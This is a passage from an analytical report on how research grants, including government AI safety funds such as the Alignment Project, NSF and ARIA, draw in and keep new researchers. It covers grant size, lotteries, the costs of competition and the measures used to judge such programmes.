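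A small grant may also be more likely to change what the person it employs works on than what the professor who wins it works on. Myers studied applicants, who have reputations and often equipment tied to their old subject. A postdoctoral researcher whose contract is ending has to find a new job anyway, and £200,000 can pay for one. Claudine Tinsman moved from cyber security to AI risks in the workplace without needing $4 million.

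Myers was surprised that major funders, which pay for research and expect papers, spend almost nothing on helping scientists change focus. Likewise, the Alignment Project's grants can't cover training. *Early-career research education mentoring* describes one alternative, an American programme on HIV and mental health in which trainees took a course and could then compete for a one-year grant of $20,000.

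Flexible funding may also help scientists change topics. *Off the beaten path*, a study of why scientists enter new fields, cites evidence that the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private American funder, encouraged biomedical scientists to explore new lines of work.

### After the money ends

Bringing a scientist into a field achieves less if she soon returns to her old topic. To measure the effect of winning a grant, Myers compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances differed because of NIH's budgets. His data included almost 5,000 applications to targeted calls. The winners published more than the losers, and their papers were closer to the topic of the call, but both effects faded after four to five years. The average grant in his data provided nearly five years of funding, so the winners seem to have stayed with the topic for about as long as their funding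 lasted.

British scientists behaved in much the same way. *Do thematic funding instruments lead researchers in new directions?* (Madsen and Nielsen, 2024) compared recipients of thematic grants, for which the funder proposes the aims, with scientists who had proposed their own, using a matched sample of 10,475 grant recipients in physics, engineering and bioscience. Those with thematic grants changed topics more, but both groups tended to return towards their earlier topics when the funding expired. Matching can't rule out that scientists who choose thematic grants were already more willing to change topics.

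The Research on Research Institute (RoRI) report *Does targeted research funding reshape research landscapes?* compares targeted and ordinary grants from the Norwegian and Swiss research councils. It finds no clear evidence that targeted grants led to larger changes of topic, even temporary ones. Papers that acknowledged a targeted grant had a more distinctive focus, but the same researchers' other work changed much less. An evaluator who reads only the papers that acknowledge AISI funding could therefore easily overestimate AISI's influence. However, RoRI pooled programmes with very different aims, so the average could hide a few effective ones.

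*Evolution of funding for collaborative health research* (2023), which compared European Union and NIH programmes, found a similar gap between proposals and results. Funders' priorities changed the projects they supported more than the papers that followed. Relabelling could explain this gap, but so could the fact that many projects don't turn out as planned.

It is unclear whether funders should want scientists to change subjects at all. *Specialisation and experience of research teams* (2026) suggests that when targeted money draws researchers away from familiar subjects, their work may have less impact, and it favours funding people already in the area. But *Become a better you* (Yu, 2021) found that among more than 14,000 physicists, those who changed direction most were more likely to see their impact rise. That is only a correlation, and a physicist who moves because she has spotted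 a promising subject is in a different position from one who moves for a grant.

### The effect of applying

In *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?*, Mancuso and Broström (2026) studied 21 targeted grant calls from the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research between 2011 and 2018. The calls drew 1,234 applications, of which 152 won grants. After a call, applicants' research moved towards its topic more than that of similar scientists who hadn't applied, but the winners moved no more than the unsuccessful applicants.

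One explanation is that applicants read about the subject, find partners and develop ideas while writing a proposal, and some then pursue those ideas with other money. Another is that they may already have been moving toward the subject. Mancuso and Broström don't claim to have separated the two explanations, which is the main weakness of their study. Their finding also conflicts with Myers's, perhaps because the two studies covered different sciences and measured similarity differently.

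If writing a proposal changes what scientists work on, the call for proposals may be one of the most valuable parts of a programme, and it costs very little. However, most of the teams that applied to the Alignment Project filled in only a short form, so they probably learned less than they would have from writing a full proposal.

Prizes also seem to draw scientists to a topic without paying for their research. *Scientific Prizes and the Extraordinary Growth of Scientific Topics* (2020) found that newcomers and star scientists took up prizewinning topics in unexpectedly high numbers, although NIH funding for those topics stayed flat. Another possible explanation is that prize juries are good at spotting topics that are about to grow.

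The most encouraging evidence for funders comes from clean energy. *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research* (Popp, Gregoire-Zawilski and colleagues, 2026) compared scientists funded by the US Department of Energy and NSF with similar scientists outside the programmes. The funded scientists' research moved closer to the topic of their grant after the award. The effect was largest for ARPA-E, an energy agency modelled on DARPA that tries to attract newcomers, and smaller for NSF's general calls.

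This suggests that a funder that tries can recruit outsiders, which is encouraging for AISI's attempt to restate alignment in the language of economics or physics. But Popp and colleagues compared grant recipients with matched scientists rather than with rejected applicants. If the Swedish result holds for energy too, some of the apparent effect of ARPA-E's money may come from applying for it.

### Young researchers and seed grants

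A funder can also try to produce new scientists instead of redirecting established ones, though the evidence on this is thinner. In *How DOEs Government Funding Fuel Scientists*, Dugoua (2025) notes that economic models of clean energy often assume a fixed supply of researchers. She tests this assumption by counting doctoral dissertations on energy from 1980 to 2020. She also cites earlier work in which new inventors responded less to incentives than inventors already in clean technology. But inventors who file patents may behave differently from doctoral students.

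NIH's experience suggests that steady funding matters for young scientists. Its budget roughly doubled around the turn of the century, and the number of young lead researchers in basic biomedical science rose. But the number of young scientists holding NIH's main research grant took about eight years longer to increase, and the end of the boom caused serious problems in the job market. This was a single episode with no control case.

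The reported results of seed grants are much more impressive. The University of North Carolina's medical research institute put $23.4 million into 933 pilot projects, an average of about $25,000 each. *Evaluating a CTSA-funded pilot grant program* credits the projects with helping to win $219 million in later grants, or $9.36 for every dollar. Only a quarter of the projects had led to a publication by 2018.

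A smaller American programme did even better by this measure. *Evaluating the impact of clinical and translational pilot funding* reports that nine of 14 pilot projects in the Great Plains region won later funding, which came to $15.23 for every dollar spent. With so few projects, one award can greatly affect the return. Without the largest later award, worth $2.5 million, it falls to about $11.

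Universities give pilot money to researchers who look likely to win more, so these ratios don't show how much of the later funding the seed grants caused. If the North Carolina researchers would have won $150 million of their $219 million anyway, the pilots brought in $69 million, or just under $3 for every dollar of pilot money. That would still be a good result for the university, but the money came from other funders, who would otherwise have given it to someone else.

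North Carolina could make a better estimate by using its own files to compare the later careers of people who narrowly won grants with those of people who narrowly missed them. Morozumi, Patel and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation and structure of the pilot funding program*, counted 2,777 proposals and 925 funded projects in the university's programme, which leaves more than 1,800 unsuccessful. Many programmes lack even basic records. *Building a Diverse Workforce and Thinkforce to Reduce Health Disparities*, a review of research centres at American minority-serving institutions, found that many of the centres' pilot schemes had too little data to judge whether the schemes had worked.

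### The cost of a newcomer

Suppose a government gives 20 grants of £200,000, for a total of £4 million. Twelve go to teams already working on AI safety, five to teams that have renamed existing work, and three to newcomers. The cost of bringing someone into the field depends heavily on which teams the government counts. The last two rows of the table assume that one of the three newcomers would have come without the grant, and that one of the other two leaves when the money ends.

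| What the government counts | Number | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| Grants | 20 | £200,000 |
| Teams that look new, including the five that renamed their work | 8 | £500,000 |
| Real newcomers | 3 | £1.33 million |
| Newcomers who came because of the grant | 2 | £2 million |
| Newcomers who came because of the grant and stayed | 1 | £4 million |

A press release would probably use a figure from one of the first two rows. The renamed projects particularly distort the figures because they are easy to mistake for successes. If reviewers had spotted all five and funded newcomers instead, with grants of the same size, the cost per real newcomer would have fallen from £1.33 million to £500,000.

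The other 17 grants may still have produced extra research. If four of the 12 established teams would have done the same work with other money, the grants paid for eight extra projects from that group. Adding the two newcomers who came because of the grant makes ten, at £400,000 each. These extra projects are the programme's additionality, which can be high even when few people enter the field. An established team may also hire someone from outside the field, who won't appear in a count of lead researchers.

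A grant can also produce very little extra research. Winning a standard NIH grant, worth roughly $1.7 million, led scientists to publish only about one more paper over the next five years, probably because rejected applicants found money elsewhere. AI safety has fewer funders than biomedicine, so a rejected team is less likely to find other funding, and each grant may add more research.

### Would AI researchers move more cheaply?

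There are good reasons to think a grant can draw scientists into AI alignment, since the move requires little new equipment. Myers notes that a single piece of biomedical equipment often costs more than $100,000, whereas a statistician who takes up alignment can keep her laptop and rent computing power, or get it free from one of the Alignment Project's backers. In Physics Today's *The promises and perils of a mid career pivot*, the physicist Mark Raizen, who changed fields in mid-career, says he didn't need expensive new equipment and that needing it would have been a barrier. He also had unrestricted money from his endowed chair, which most young academics don't have.

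Some researchers barely need to change their methods to work on AI safety. Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, for example, applied mechanism design, which they had studied for years, to AI systems. Many scientists also want to work on the subject, unlike some of the neglected topics NIH had to advertise.

But the need for new equipment is only one of the things that make it hard to change fields. Myers also lists specialised knowledge, personal preferences and social pressures, which affect computer scientists as much as biologists. A professor of computer vision who switches to AI safety has to learn a new literature and compete with people who already know it. When it is easier to switch, it is also easier to switch back, or to rename a project without switching at all.

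AI firms pay far more than universities, which makes it harder to keep researchers. A year spent learning about alignment also makes a young researcher more attractive to those firms. A grant large enough to bring her into the field may be much too small to keep her at a university. If she joins a company's safety team, she stays in the field, but the public loses an independent expert. If she joins a team that builds more powerful models, the grant may have trained someone to work against its purpose.

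The speed of AI progress also reduces the reward for changing topic. A biologist who spends two years learning about a disease can use that knowledge for decades, but a study of one generation of AI models may be out of date before a journal publishes it. ARIA dropped its £18 million plan for specialised models largely because commercial ones had improved quickly. But rapid change also makes old expertise less valuable, which gives AI researchers more reason to switch.

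£200,000 probably does more to attract people to AI safety than to biomedicine, especially theorists and postdoctoral researchers. But there is less reason to expect the newcomers to stay. The scientists Myers studied tended to move away from a topic after four or five years, when their grants had largely run out, and AISI's systemic grants lasted only one year.

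## Many small grants or a few large ones, and the cost of choosing

With £4 million, a funder can give four grants of £1 million, 20 of £200,000 or 80 of £50,000. A larger grant is more likely to persuade a scientist to change topic, but fewer people can receive one. Most research on grant size measures papers and citations rather than the number of newcomers to a field, and it generally favours spreading the money.

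### What a bigger grant buys

*Concentration or dispersal of research funding?* (Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen, 2019) reviewed 92 papers on the subject. Nineteen studies compared grant size with what the recipients achieved. In 17 of them, larger grants produced worse results, made no difference, or brought diminishing gains above a certain size. The other two found that more money brought better results, but didn't check whether the gains shrank as grants grew.

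The point at which extra money stops helping much varies widely. At one American medical institute, laboratories gained only modestly from funding above $250,000 to $300,000. At another, returns to basic research diminished only above about $4.5 million. Nearly half of the 92 papers cover medicine, so an AI safety funder can't simply copy their figures. Citations are also a poor measure of a project meant to help a hospital or a regulator.

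Fortin and Currie (2013), in *Big Science vs. Little Science*, studied 374 Canadian researchers in animal biology, chemistry and ecology. They assumed that a researcher's impact *I* depends on funding *F* in this way:

*I* = *aF*^*b*,

where *a* and *b* are numbers estimated from the data. If *b* is 1, doubling a grant doubles the impact. For the number of papers published, *b* was about 0.4 in animal biology and ecology and 0.84 in chemistry. At 0.4, doubling one researcher's grant produces 32% more papers, while giving the extra money to a second, similar researcher produces 100% more.

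A funder seeking major discoveries does better to give two researchers average grants than to give one researcher twice as much. When Fortin and Currie compared these options, they found that the better-funded researcher's top paper would attract 58% more citations than that of one researcher on an average grant, but 14% fewer than the best paper from the pair. The pair does better because researchers differ greatly, for reasons that have little to do with money.

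The Canadian council didn't award its grants at random. It presumably gave more to stronger researchers, which would make large grants look better than they are. But some research costs more per paper, which would make large grants look worse.

### When a grant is too small

The Canadian grants paid for things like supplies, fieldwork and students. Even so, Fortin and Currie saw signs that impact didn't rise with funding until a grant reached roughly C$16,000 to C$25,000 a year, though they had too little data to be sure.

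An AI safety grant often has to pay for a person, which raises its minimum useful size. A postdoctoral researcher costs C$96,000 a year at the University of Toronto's rate, or a little over £50,000. The Alignment Project's smallest award is £50,000, which would pay for about nine months of that researcher's time after 20% for overheads. That is enough to finish a study already under way, but hardly enough to attract a newcomer.

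Small awards work best when someone else pays the salaries. An economist can use £50,000 to run an experiment, and a mathematician can use it to visit collaborators. Small awards work badly when a project needs new staff or long preparation. A team studying AI on hospital wards, for example, may spend six months of a one-year grant getting permission to see patients' records.

Bloch, Schneider and Sinkjær's *Size, Accumulation and Performance for Research Grants* (2016) reports that research groups seem to need about five to eight members to work well, and finds no conclusive evidence that much larger groups do better. A small grant can't pay for a group that size, but it can pay for one more person in an existing group. Small grants may therefore suit established groups better than a newcomer working alone, which is a drawback for a programme meant to attract newcomers.

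Supporters also say that large grants pay for expensive equipment, attract good staff and give researchers the security to take risks. Critics reply that the leader of a big group can end up as a full-time manager. Aagaard and colleagues conclude that grants can be too small or too large to be efficient. AISI's £200,000 awards look big enough for many projects in theory or social science. Their length is probably the bigger problem, because a newcomer could often do more with £100,000 a year for two years.

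### The advantage of having won before

Scientists who have won a grant are more likely to win another. Sociologists call this the Matthew effect, after a line in the Gospel of Matthew about the rich getting richer. The effect is hard to measure because the winners may simply be better scientists.

The main Dutch grant programme for young scientists ranked applicants by score and funded everyone above a cut-off. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) compares the two lowest-ranked winners in each competition with the two highest-ranked losers. Their scores were almost identical, so luck largely decided who won.

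| What happened later | Just below the line | Just above the line |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Were full professors 10 to 16 years later | 19% | 28% |

After eight years, applicants who had narrowly won the original €250,000 grant had received about €180,000 more from later grants than those who had narrowly missed it. Yet they had not published more or been cited more. The first grant seems to have helped them win more funding without measurably improving their research.

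Part of the gap arose because some of the losers stopped applying. Among those who applied for a mid-career grant, about 44% of the earlier winners succeeded, compared with 25% of the earlier losers. If the losers had applied as often as the winners and still succeeded 25% of the time, about 15% of them would have won a grant instead of 10%, closing a little under a third of the gap.

The effect may be unusually strong in the Netherlands, where this programme is the main source of money for young scientists. But *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, a British study, found a similar pattern. Winners later raised more money, with no other overall difference in their academic output, although women who won gained more citations than women who didn't.

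*Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* points out that some Matthew effect is reasonable, because better researchers should win more often. But that doesn't justify a large gap between people with nearly identical scores.

Universities often judge seed grants by how much later funding the recipients win, as the University of North Carolina did. The Dutch winners would have done very well by that measure, even though their grants had no visible effect on their publications. AI safety funders should therefore look at the research as well as the follow-on money.

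The Matthew effect also works against newcomers, who have no earlier safety grants to put on an application. Bol and colleagues question whether reviewers should see an applicant's past awards. They also suggest telling unsuccessful applicants how close they came, which costs almost nothing. The teams that the Alignment Project shortlisted but did not fund would be obvious people to encourage in this way. Bol and colleagues think smaller grants to more scientists might also reduce the inequality where equipment is cheap, as it is in much AI safety research.

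### How competition wastes effort

Choosing the winners also takes time, much of it the applicants'. Academics at leading American universities spent 19% of their available research time preparing grant proposals, according to a survey cited in *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2019).

Gross and Bergstrom built a mathematical model of a grant competition. Each researcher has an idea of a certain value and decides how much work to put into the proposal. More work improves the chance of winning but takes time away from research. A strong proposal is easier to write for a good idea than for a poor one, which is why proposals help a funder find good ideas. Writing a proposal also improves the idea, so they count a third of the work as useful and the rest as waste.

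In the simplest version, reviewers judge perfectly and researchers with no chance of winning don't apply. If the weakest idea that gets funding is worth *v*\*, then in Gross and Bergstrom's main example a winner with an idea worth *v* wastes work worth

(*v*\*)² / *v*.

The researcher with the weakest winning idea therefore wastes as much as the idea is worth. Those with better ideas waste less, but still have to meet the standard that competition sets.

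The table shows this calculation for a funder that supports 45% of researchers and one that supports 7.5%, roughly the Alignment Project's success rate. In the example, ideas are worth between 0.25 and 1, and poor ones are more common. The last row assumes that winning also brings a researcher prestige worth 0.25, which makes everyone work harder on proposals without improving the research.

| Average per funded project | 45% funded | 7.5% funded |
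|---|---|---|
| Value of the research | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Value of the work wasted on proposals | 0.38 | 0.73 |
| What is left | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| What is left if winning also brings prestige | 0.09 | −0.10 |

A stricter funder picks better projects, but applicants waste so much effort that science gains less from each grant. When applicants also want the prestige of winning, the competition does more harm than good.

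Gross and Bergstrom chose their numbers to illustrate the model, so the table doesn't estimate the losses in any real programme. Real reviewers also make mistakes, which reduces the waste because applicants have less reason to perfect a proposal when the result depends partly on luck.

A funder can also deliberately use luck by holding a lottery. Suppose the stricter funder lets the best 45% of researchers into a draw and funds one in six. Each entrant has a one-in-six chance of winning, so each puts in about a sixth as much effort. The average project is then worth 0.66 instead of 0.86, but the waste falls to 0.38. The funder gets the same results per grant as in the 45% column, about twice what it got without the lottery.

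The model doesn't cover whether grants should be large or small. It may also undervalue proposals as a way of bringing people into a field. If applicants move towards a topic even when they don't get a grant, as Mancuso and Broström's Swedish study suggests, more than a third of the work on proposals may be useful.

### What a short first stage saves

AISI tried to reduce the burden by asking for a short form first. The time saved depends on how long the applications took, which AISI hasn't published. The example below uses the Alignment Project's numbers, treating "more than 800" as 800, and assumes that a short application takes three working days and a full one takes ten.

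| | Short form first | Full proposals from everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Short applications | 800 × 3 = 2,400 days | – |
| Full applications | 101 × 10 = 1,010 days | 800 × 10 = 8,000 days |
| Total | 3,410 days | 8,000 days |
| For each of 60 awards | 57 days | 133 days |

If a day of a researcher's time is worth £500, the two-stage process costs applicants about £28,000 for each award. That is about 6% of a £450,000 grant but more than half of a £50,000 one. If every applicant had to write a full proposal, the cost would be about £67,000 per award, more than the smaller grant is worth. A funder that wants to give many small grants therefore needs a very simple way of choosing them.

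The saving may be smaller in practice, because applicants can spend longer on a short form when a lot depends on it. Gross and Bergstrom give two examples. In 2012, two NSF divisions introduced a short first stage, partly to reduce applicants' work, but the total work barely fell and NSF later dropped the stage. In 2014, Australia's medical research council halved the length of its application form, and researchers spent more time on it than before.

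In the example, the two-stage process would save nothing if teams spent nearly nine days on each short application. That seems unlikely for a form of just over 1,200 words, but a team hoping for £1 million might well spend more than three days on it.

### The British Academy's lottery

The British Academy, which supports the humanities and social sciences, has used a partial lottery since 2022 for grants of up to £10,000. Its Fellows decide which applications are good enough to fund, and the Academy then picks the winners from those at random.

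The biggest change has been in who applies. The British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that applications rose from about 600 a round to over 1,100. The share of applications from researchers of Asian or British Asian heritage rose from 13% to 19%, and their share of awards from 11% to 17%. Researchers outside Oxford, Cambridge and London, together with independent scholars, won 87% of awards, up from 85%.

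Other things changed in those years too, so a before-and-after comparison could mislead. Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025), in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation … change the characteristics of applicants?*, therefore compared the scheme with two of the Academy's fellowships. They still found about 500 extra applicants a year and an especially large rise among Asian and British Asian researchers. One of the three authors works for the Academy.

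Random selection alone probably doesn't explain the change. Before the trial began, Barnett and Philip Clarke of Oxford analysed earlier rounds and found that a draw would not have changed the mix of winners by gender, ethnicity, institution or region, according to Campus Morning Mail's *Brits trial lucky dip for research funding*. The Academy's chief executive, Hetan Shah, told Times Higher Education that he thinks announcing a lottery encouraged applications from people who had previously ruled themselves out (*Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars*, 2025). Such encouragement would be useful to an AI safety funder, since a sociologist or nurse may assume that computer scientists will win all the grants.

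Shah also said that applicants who lost the draw could tell their universities they had passed the quality test. His evidence is anecdotal, but if a lottery makes rejection less discouraging, it might weaken the part of the Matthew effect that comes from unsuccessful applicants giving up.

The British Academy's success has made its awards more competitive, and in 2025–26 it funded 244 of more than 1,200 applications, or 19%. The Academy also wanted to save applicants time, but with 1,100 applications instead of 600, each would have to take about 45% less time to keep the total time spent applying the same. Fellows still have to read every application. A German funder went further and held its lottery before peer review. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* also links that change to lower estimated costs.

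A lottery also makes it much easier to find out what a grant achieves. Clarke hopes to learn whether the Academy's grants help people publish more or stay in academia, according to an article on the Scottish Community Alliance's website. About 60% of applicants have passed the quality test in each round. At that rate, a round of 1,200 applicants leaves nearly 500 people who qualified but lost the draw, and Clarke can compare them with the winners.

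A lottery would suit small, exploratory awards such as AISI's systemic grants, and AISI had said it might use one for them. It would suit a £1 million project less well, because at that size a funder can examine each proposal carefully and loses more by choosing badly.

### AI-written proposals and the reforms of 2026

AI has made grant proposals much easier to write. An AI agent can study a researcher's publications, the funder's criteria and earlier winning proposals before writing a new one. Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon of University College London warned in *Nature* in 2026 that the funding system may no longer be fit for purpose, according to a summary on the blog mundo1phone (2026).

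In Gross and Bergstrom's model, making proposals easier for everyone to write doesn't reduce wasted effort, because applicants compete by improving them further. If AI makes proposals easier to write and can also make a poor idea look as convincing as a good one, funders may receive more applications and reviewers will learn less from each.

In September 2026 UKRI announced eight measures to deal with AI and the growing number of applications. It wanted to at least halve processing times by 2031. From October, it would do more to limit applications where it expected very many, and interview applicants for riskier awards. It would also have applicants review each other's proposals more often, and test letting its staff reject weak proposals before outside experts see them.

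UKRI also plans larger and longer awards for the priorities of government and society, partly to reduce the burden on applicants. But fewer, larger grants reduce the burden only if fewer teams apply. If 800 teams compete for 30 large grants instead of 60 smaller ones, they write as many applications and their chance of success halves. UKRI's limits on applications could prevent this, though universities might then put forward their best-known researchers. Research on grant size also gives little reason to expect larger awards to produce more science per pound.

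UKRI is more cautious about using AI to judge proposals. It will start by running AI on old applications and comparing the results with its reviewers' decisions. This is a sensible first step, but an AI system that matched those decisions would also repeat the reviewers' mistakes.

CRANE, a cyber security research network that UKRI supports, was less careful. According to ThreatCluster's *CRANE Launches Funding Call for Cybersecurity Research Projects* (2026), it offered up to £50,000 a project from a total of about £580,000. That is enough for 11 projects at the maximum. The call welcomed early-career researchers and let them request funding for their own salaries, as a programme to bring new people into AI safety might.

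CRANE then used AI "triage" to reject half of the proposals. After academics protested, it agreed to reassess all of them, as Times Higher Education reported in *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026). Thorough expert review is expensive compared with a £50,000 grant, so the appeal of triage is understandable. But an AI system trained on past successes might reject newcomers with unusual ideas. A lottery among proposals that passed a quick human check would also have been cheap, and easier to defend.

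In the United States, NSF uses both short and long grants. In 2026 it announced 12 funding opportunities worth more than $1.5 billion, according to ExecutiveGov. Researchers can apply for up to five years of funding where the science justifies it, and NSF encourages them to use its existing rapid, short-term grants to test new ideas. That resembles AISI's original plan for the systemic grants.

NSF will also use some of these competitions to study how award length, funding speed and review method affect the quality and ambition of research. The results would be most useful if NSF assigned some award lengths at random among good proposals. Otherwise, researchers with easy projects may choose the short grants, making those grants look better than they are.

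## Who the programmes have brought in, and how they compare

Governments have tried a wide range of award sizes and rules for AI safety grants. In the table below, a dash means the funder does not seem to have published the information.

| Programme | Years | Total money | Each award | Length | Who chooses | Who may lead | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | 2023–24 | $20m planned | Up to $1.5m | Up to 4 years | NSF officials, after outside review | US universities and non-profits | – |
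| TRAILS seed grants, fourth round | 2026 | $515,000 | $40,000–160,000 | – | TRAILS | – | – |
| AI Forge | From 2026 | $40m | Up to $1.5m in the first cycle | 1 year | Governing Council | US universities | – |
| UK Systemic AI Safety Grants | 2024–26 | Up to £4m | Up to £200,000 | 1 year | AISI, after a panel | Researchers in the UK | Under 7% |
| UK Challenge Fund | 2025 | £5m | £50,000–200,000 | – | AISI | Universities and non-profits in any country | – |
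| Alignment Project | From 2025 | £27m | £50,000–1m | 6–24 months | Selection board, after a panel | Universities, non-profits and companies in any country | At most 7.5% |
| CIFAR Catalyst Projects | 2025–26 | Over C$2m | Up to C$140,000 | 1–2 years | CIFAR, with outside experts | Professors at Canadian universities | – |
| India, Safe & Trusted AI | From 2023 | ₹20.46 crore (under £2m) | About ₹1.6 crore on average, at most | Up to 2 years | Selection committee | Indian universities and companies | 0.4%, then about 1% |
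| ARIA, Safeguarded AI | 2024–27 | £59m | About £330,000 to £4.7m | – | One director | Universities, companies and independent researchers | – |

All nine programmes fund projects, not permanent jobs, and most awards last two years or less. The programmes differ much more in who may lead a project. For example, a physicist in Brazil could apply to the Alignment Project but to none of the American or Canadian programmes.

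NSF, TRAILS, CIFAR and India have each made at least two rounds of awards, while AISI has run three funds once each. In 2025 AISI encouraged applicants rejected by its first two funds to apply to the Alignment Project, which gave them something like a second round.

The success rates are only roughly comparable, because India's applicants could write up to 20 pages while the Alignment Project's filled in a short form. The Frontier Model Forum reports that the 11 winners from the AI companies' own fund came from more than 100 proposals, so the odds there were not much better than AISI's.

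Two awards from NSF's second round bring the documented total for its programme to at least $13.2 million. Adams (2024) reports in *Improving the safety of LLM foundation models* that Han Zhao and Tong Zhang of the University of Illinois won $800,000 to monitor and certify the safety of the general-purpose models behind chatbots. The University of New Hampshire's *SLES* describes the other award, which provides $1,499,417, just under the $1.5 million ceiling, for research on robots that learn from human demonstrations how to help older people live at home. The Illinois project is closer to current worries about advanced AI than most of the first-round projects.

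### Four measures of a broader field

A funder that wants to know whether it has broadened the field could measure four things:

- reach, meaning who applies
- entry, meaning how many winners had done no AI safety work before
- spread, meaning how many disciplines, countries and institutions the winners come from
- persistence, meaning how many people are still in the field two years after the grant

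A programme can do well on one measure and badly on another. For example, a call might attract applicants from 50 countries but fund only professors who already run safety groups. The next table shows what the funders have published on reach and spread.

| Programme | Reach | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| NSF | Nothing | Winning institutions and project summaries |
| TRAILS | Nothing | Leaders, subjects and institutions |
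| AI Forge | 129 participating institutions | No winners yet |
| Systemic grants | More than 300 applications | Leaders, organisations and project titles |
| Challenge Fund | More than 100 applications by June 2025 | Nothing |
| Alignment Project | More than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries | A list of winners, who work in eight countries |
| CIFAR | Nothing | Leaders, universities and project summaries |
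| India | 2,000 proposals, then more than 400 | Institutions and themes |
| ARIA | Nothing | Teams and their fields, in ARIA's *Funded projects* |

None of the nine programmes seems to have published figures on how many researchers entered the field or stayed in it. It is too early to measure how many stayed, because the first British and Canadian grants ran until 2026 and a check two years later will not be possible before 2028.

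By contrast, a funder can measure entry on the day it makes its awards. The AI Security Institute (AISI) asked every Alignment Project applicant for a link to a Google Scholar, ORCID or LinkedIn profile. Applicants also had to declare any other funding for the project, according to AISI's answers to applicants' questions. AISI could use the profiles to work out, with fairly little effort, how many of its 60 winning teams were new to the field. It could check the same profiles again a few years later and compare the winners with the teams it shortlisted but turned down.

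A programme can look broad or narrow depending on whether the funder counts disciplines or institutions. CIFAR's second Catalyst round brought in sociologists, economists and experts in Indigenous governance, but three universities (Toronto, British Columbia and Waterloo) lead seven of the eight projects, according to Davidson's list. By comparison, the 20 British systemic projects have 16 lead organisations.

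The Alignment Project drew applicants from 42 countries and winners from eight, a gap that could arise without bias. At a success rate of 7.5%, a country needs about 13 applications of average quality to expect one winner, and many of the 42 may have sent only one or two. AISI could settle the question by publishing the number of applications from each country.

### Ten award leaders

Whether a grant recipient is new to AI safety depends on what counts as earlier safety work. The table sorts ten recipients, five funded by NSF and five by the Alignment Project, by their main work before their awards. Some share the lead on their projects. Dinesh Jayaraman, for example, developed his proposal with three colleagues, according to the GRASP Lab.

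| Leader | Programme | Main work before the award | Earlier field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharon Li, Wisconsin | NSF | Detecting data unlike anything a model has met | AI safety |
| Naira Hovakimyan, Illinois | NSF | Control engineering | Neighbouring |
| Nikolai Matni, Pennsylvania | NSF | Control engineering and machine learning | Neighbouring |
| Dinesh Jayaraman, Pennsylvania | NSF | Robot learning | Neighbouring |
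| Han Zhao, Illinois | NSF | Reliable and fair machine learning | Neighbouring |
| Maksym Andriushchenko, ELLIS Institute Tübingen | Alignment Project | Attacks on AI models | AI safety |
| Ben Van Roy, Stanford | Alignment Project | Reinforcement learning, with some work on alignment | AI safety |
| Dirk Bergemann, Yale | Alignment Project | Economics | Distant |
| Eva Silverstein, Stanford | Alignment Project | Physics and methods of training AI models | Distant |
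| Yonatan Kahn, Toronto | Alignment Project | Particle physics | Distant |

Li is the easiest to classify because *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), an online count of people working in the field, dates her safety group to 2020. Van Roy had already written about aligning AI agents, although he works in management science and engineering, so a funder can't identify newcomers by department alone.

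Which programme brought in more newcomers depends on whether neighbouring fields count as safety work. If they do, none of the five NSF leaders was new, compared with three of the five from the Alignment Project. If they don't, four of the NSF leaders were new, compared with the same three from the Alignment Project.

There is less to report about what the ten did after winning. Li and Zhu (2025), in *Foundations of Safety-Aware Learning in the Wild*, presented their NSF project at a workshop in February 2025. One of their examples was a driving model that labels an unknown object a billboard with 95% confidence and treats it as safe to pass. The project also covered models that handle both images and text. Bergemann published his first paper from the Alignment Project in September 2026. Most of the other Alignment Project winners have had too little time to show whether they will stay with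 the subject.

Ten people are far too few to give a reliable percentage, and they are not a random sample. Funders and universities like to publicise unusual winners such as physicists, so the true share of newcomers in the Alignment Project is probably lower than three in five. The table classifies people by their main line of research rather than a full publication list, so it could miss an obscure early paper on safety. It also leaves out the postdoctoral researchers the ten hired.

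### The lack of evaluations

No government or private donor seems to have published an independent evaluation of its AI safety research grants. The closest is CIFAR's review of its own first year, which mostly counted money, projects and experts.

Private funders have not done noticeably better. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals and new projects, has not posted an update on its grants since early 2024, according to *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), an online guide to donors.

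The best figure on how many people stay in AI safety comes from MATS, a training programme that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors. It reports that 80% of those who took part before 2025 went on to work in the field. That is impressive, but MATS is very selective, and many of its participants would probably have entered the field anyway. By contrast, a physicist who wins a grant while keeping a secure job in a physics department is much freer to return to her old subject.

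The private competition of 2015 is old enough to allow a rough check on what its winners went on to do. Four of them, Stuart Russell, Owain Evans, Paul Christiano and Katja Grace, founded or lead organisations that together had about 20 full-time staff, according to *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. Grace's AI Impacts used its 2015 grant to pay one part-time researcher and had three staff in that count.

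These four clearly stayed in the field, but their careers don't show that the grants kept them there, because they already cared about the subject and are among the best-known winners. A proper follow-up would trace all 37 projects and the best of the rejected proposals.

### How large is the field?

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, with 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. The estimate for 2022 was 300 in technical research and 100 in non-technical work. The 2025 figures come from listing known organisations and guessing the number of staff at each from its website, LinkedIn and published research.

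The true number could be much higher. One reader pointed out that each new version of the count had also raised the figures for earlier years, because the compiler kept finding people who had already been in the field for some time. The reader suggested that if this pattern continues, the true number of technical researchers in 2025 is 50% to 100% higher than the count, which would mean 900 to 1,200 people.

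The method also tends to miss scattered academics. Li's group seems to be the only one of NSF's first-round teams on the list, and a professor who works with trade unions to study AI would be easy to overlook. The count therefore can't show whether public grants have made the field grow, but it gives a sense of the field's size.

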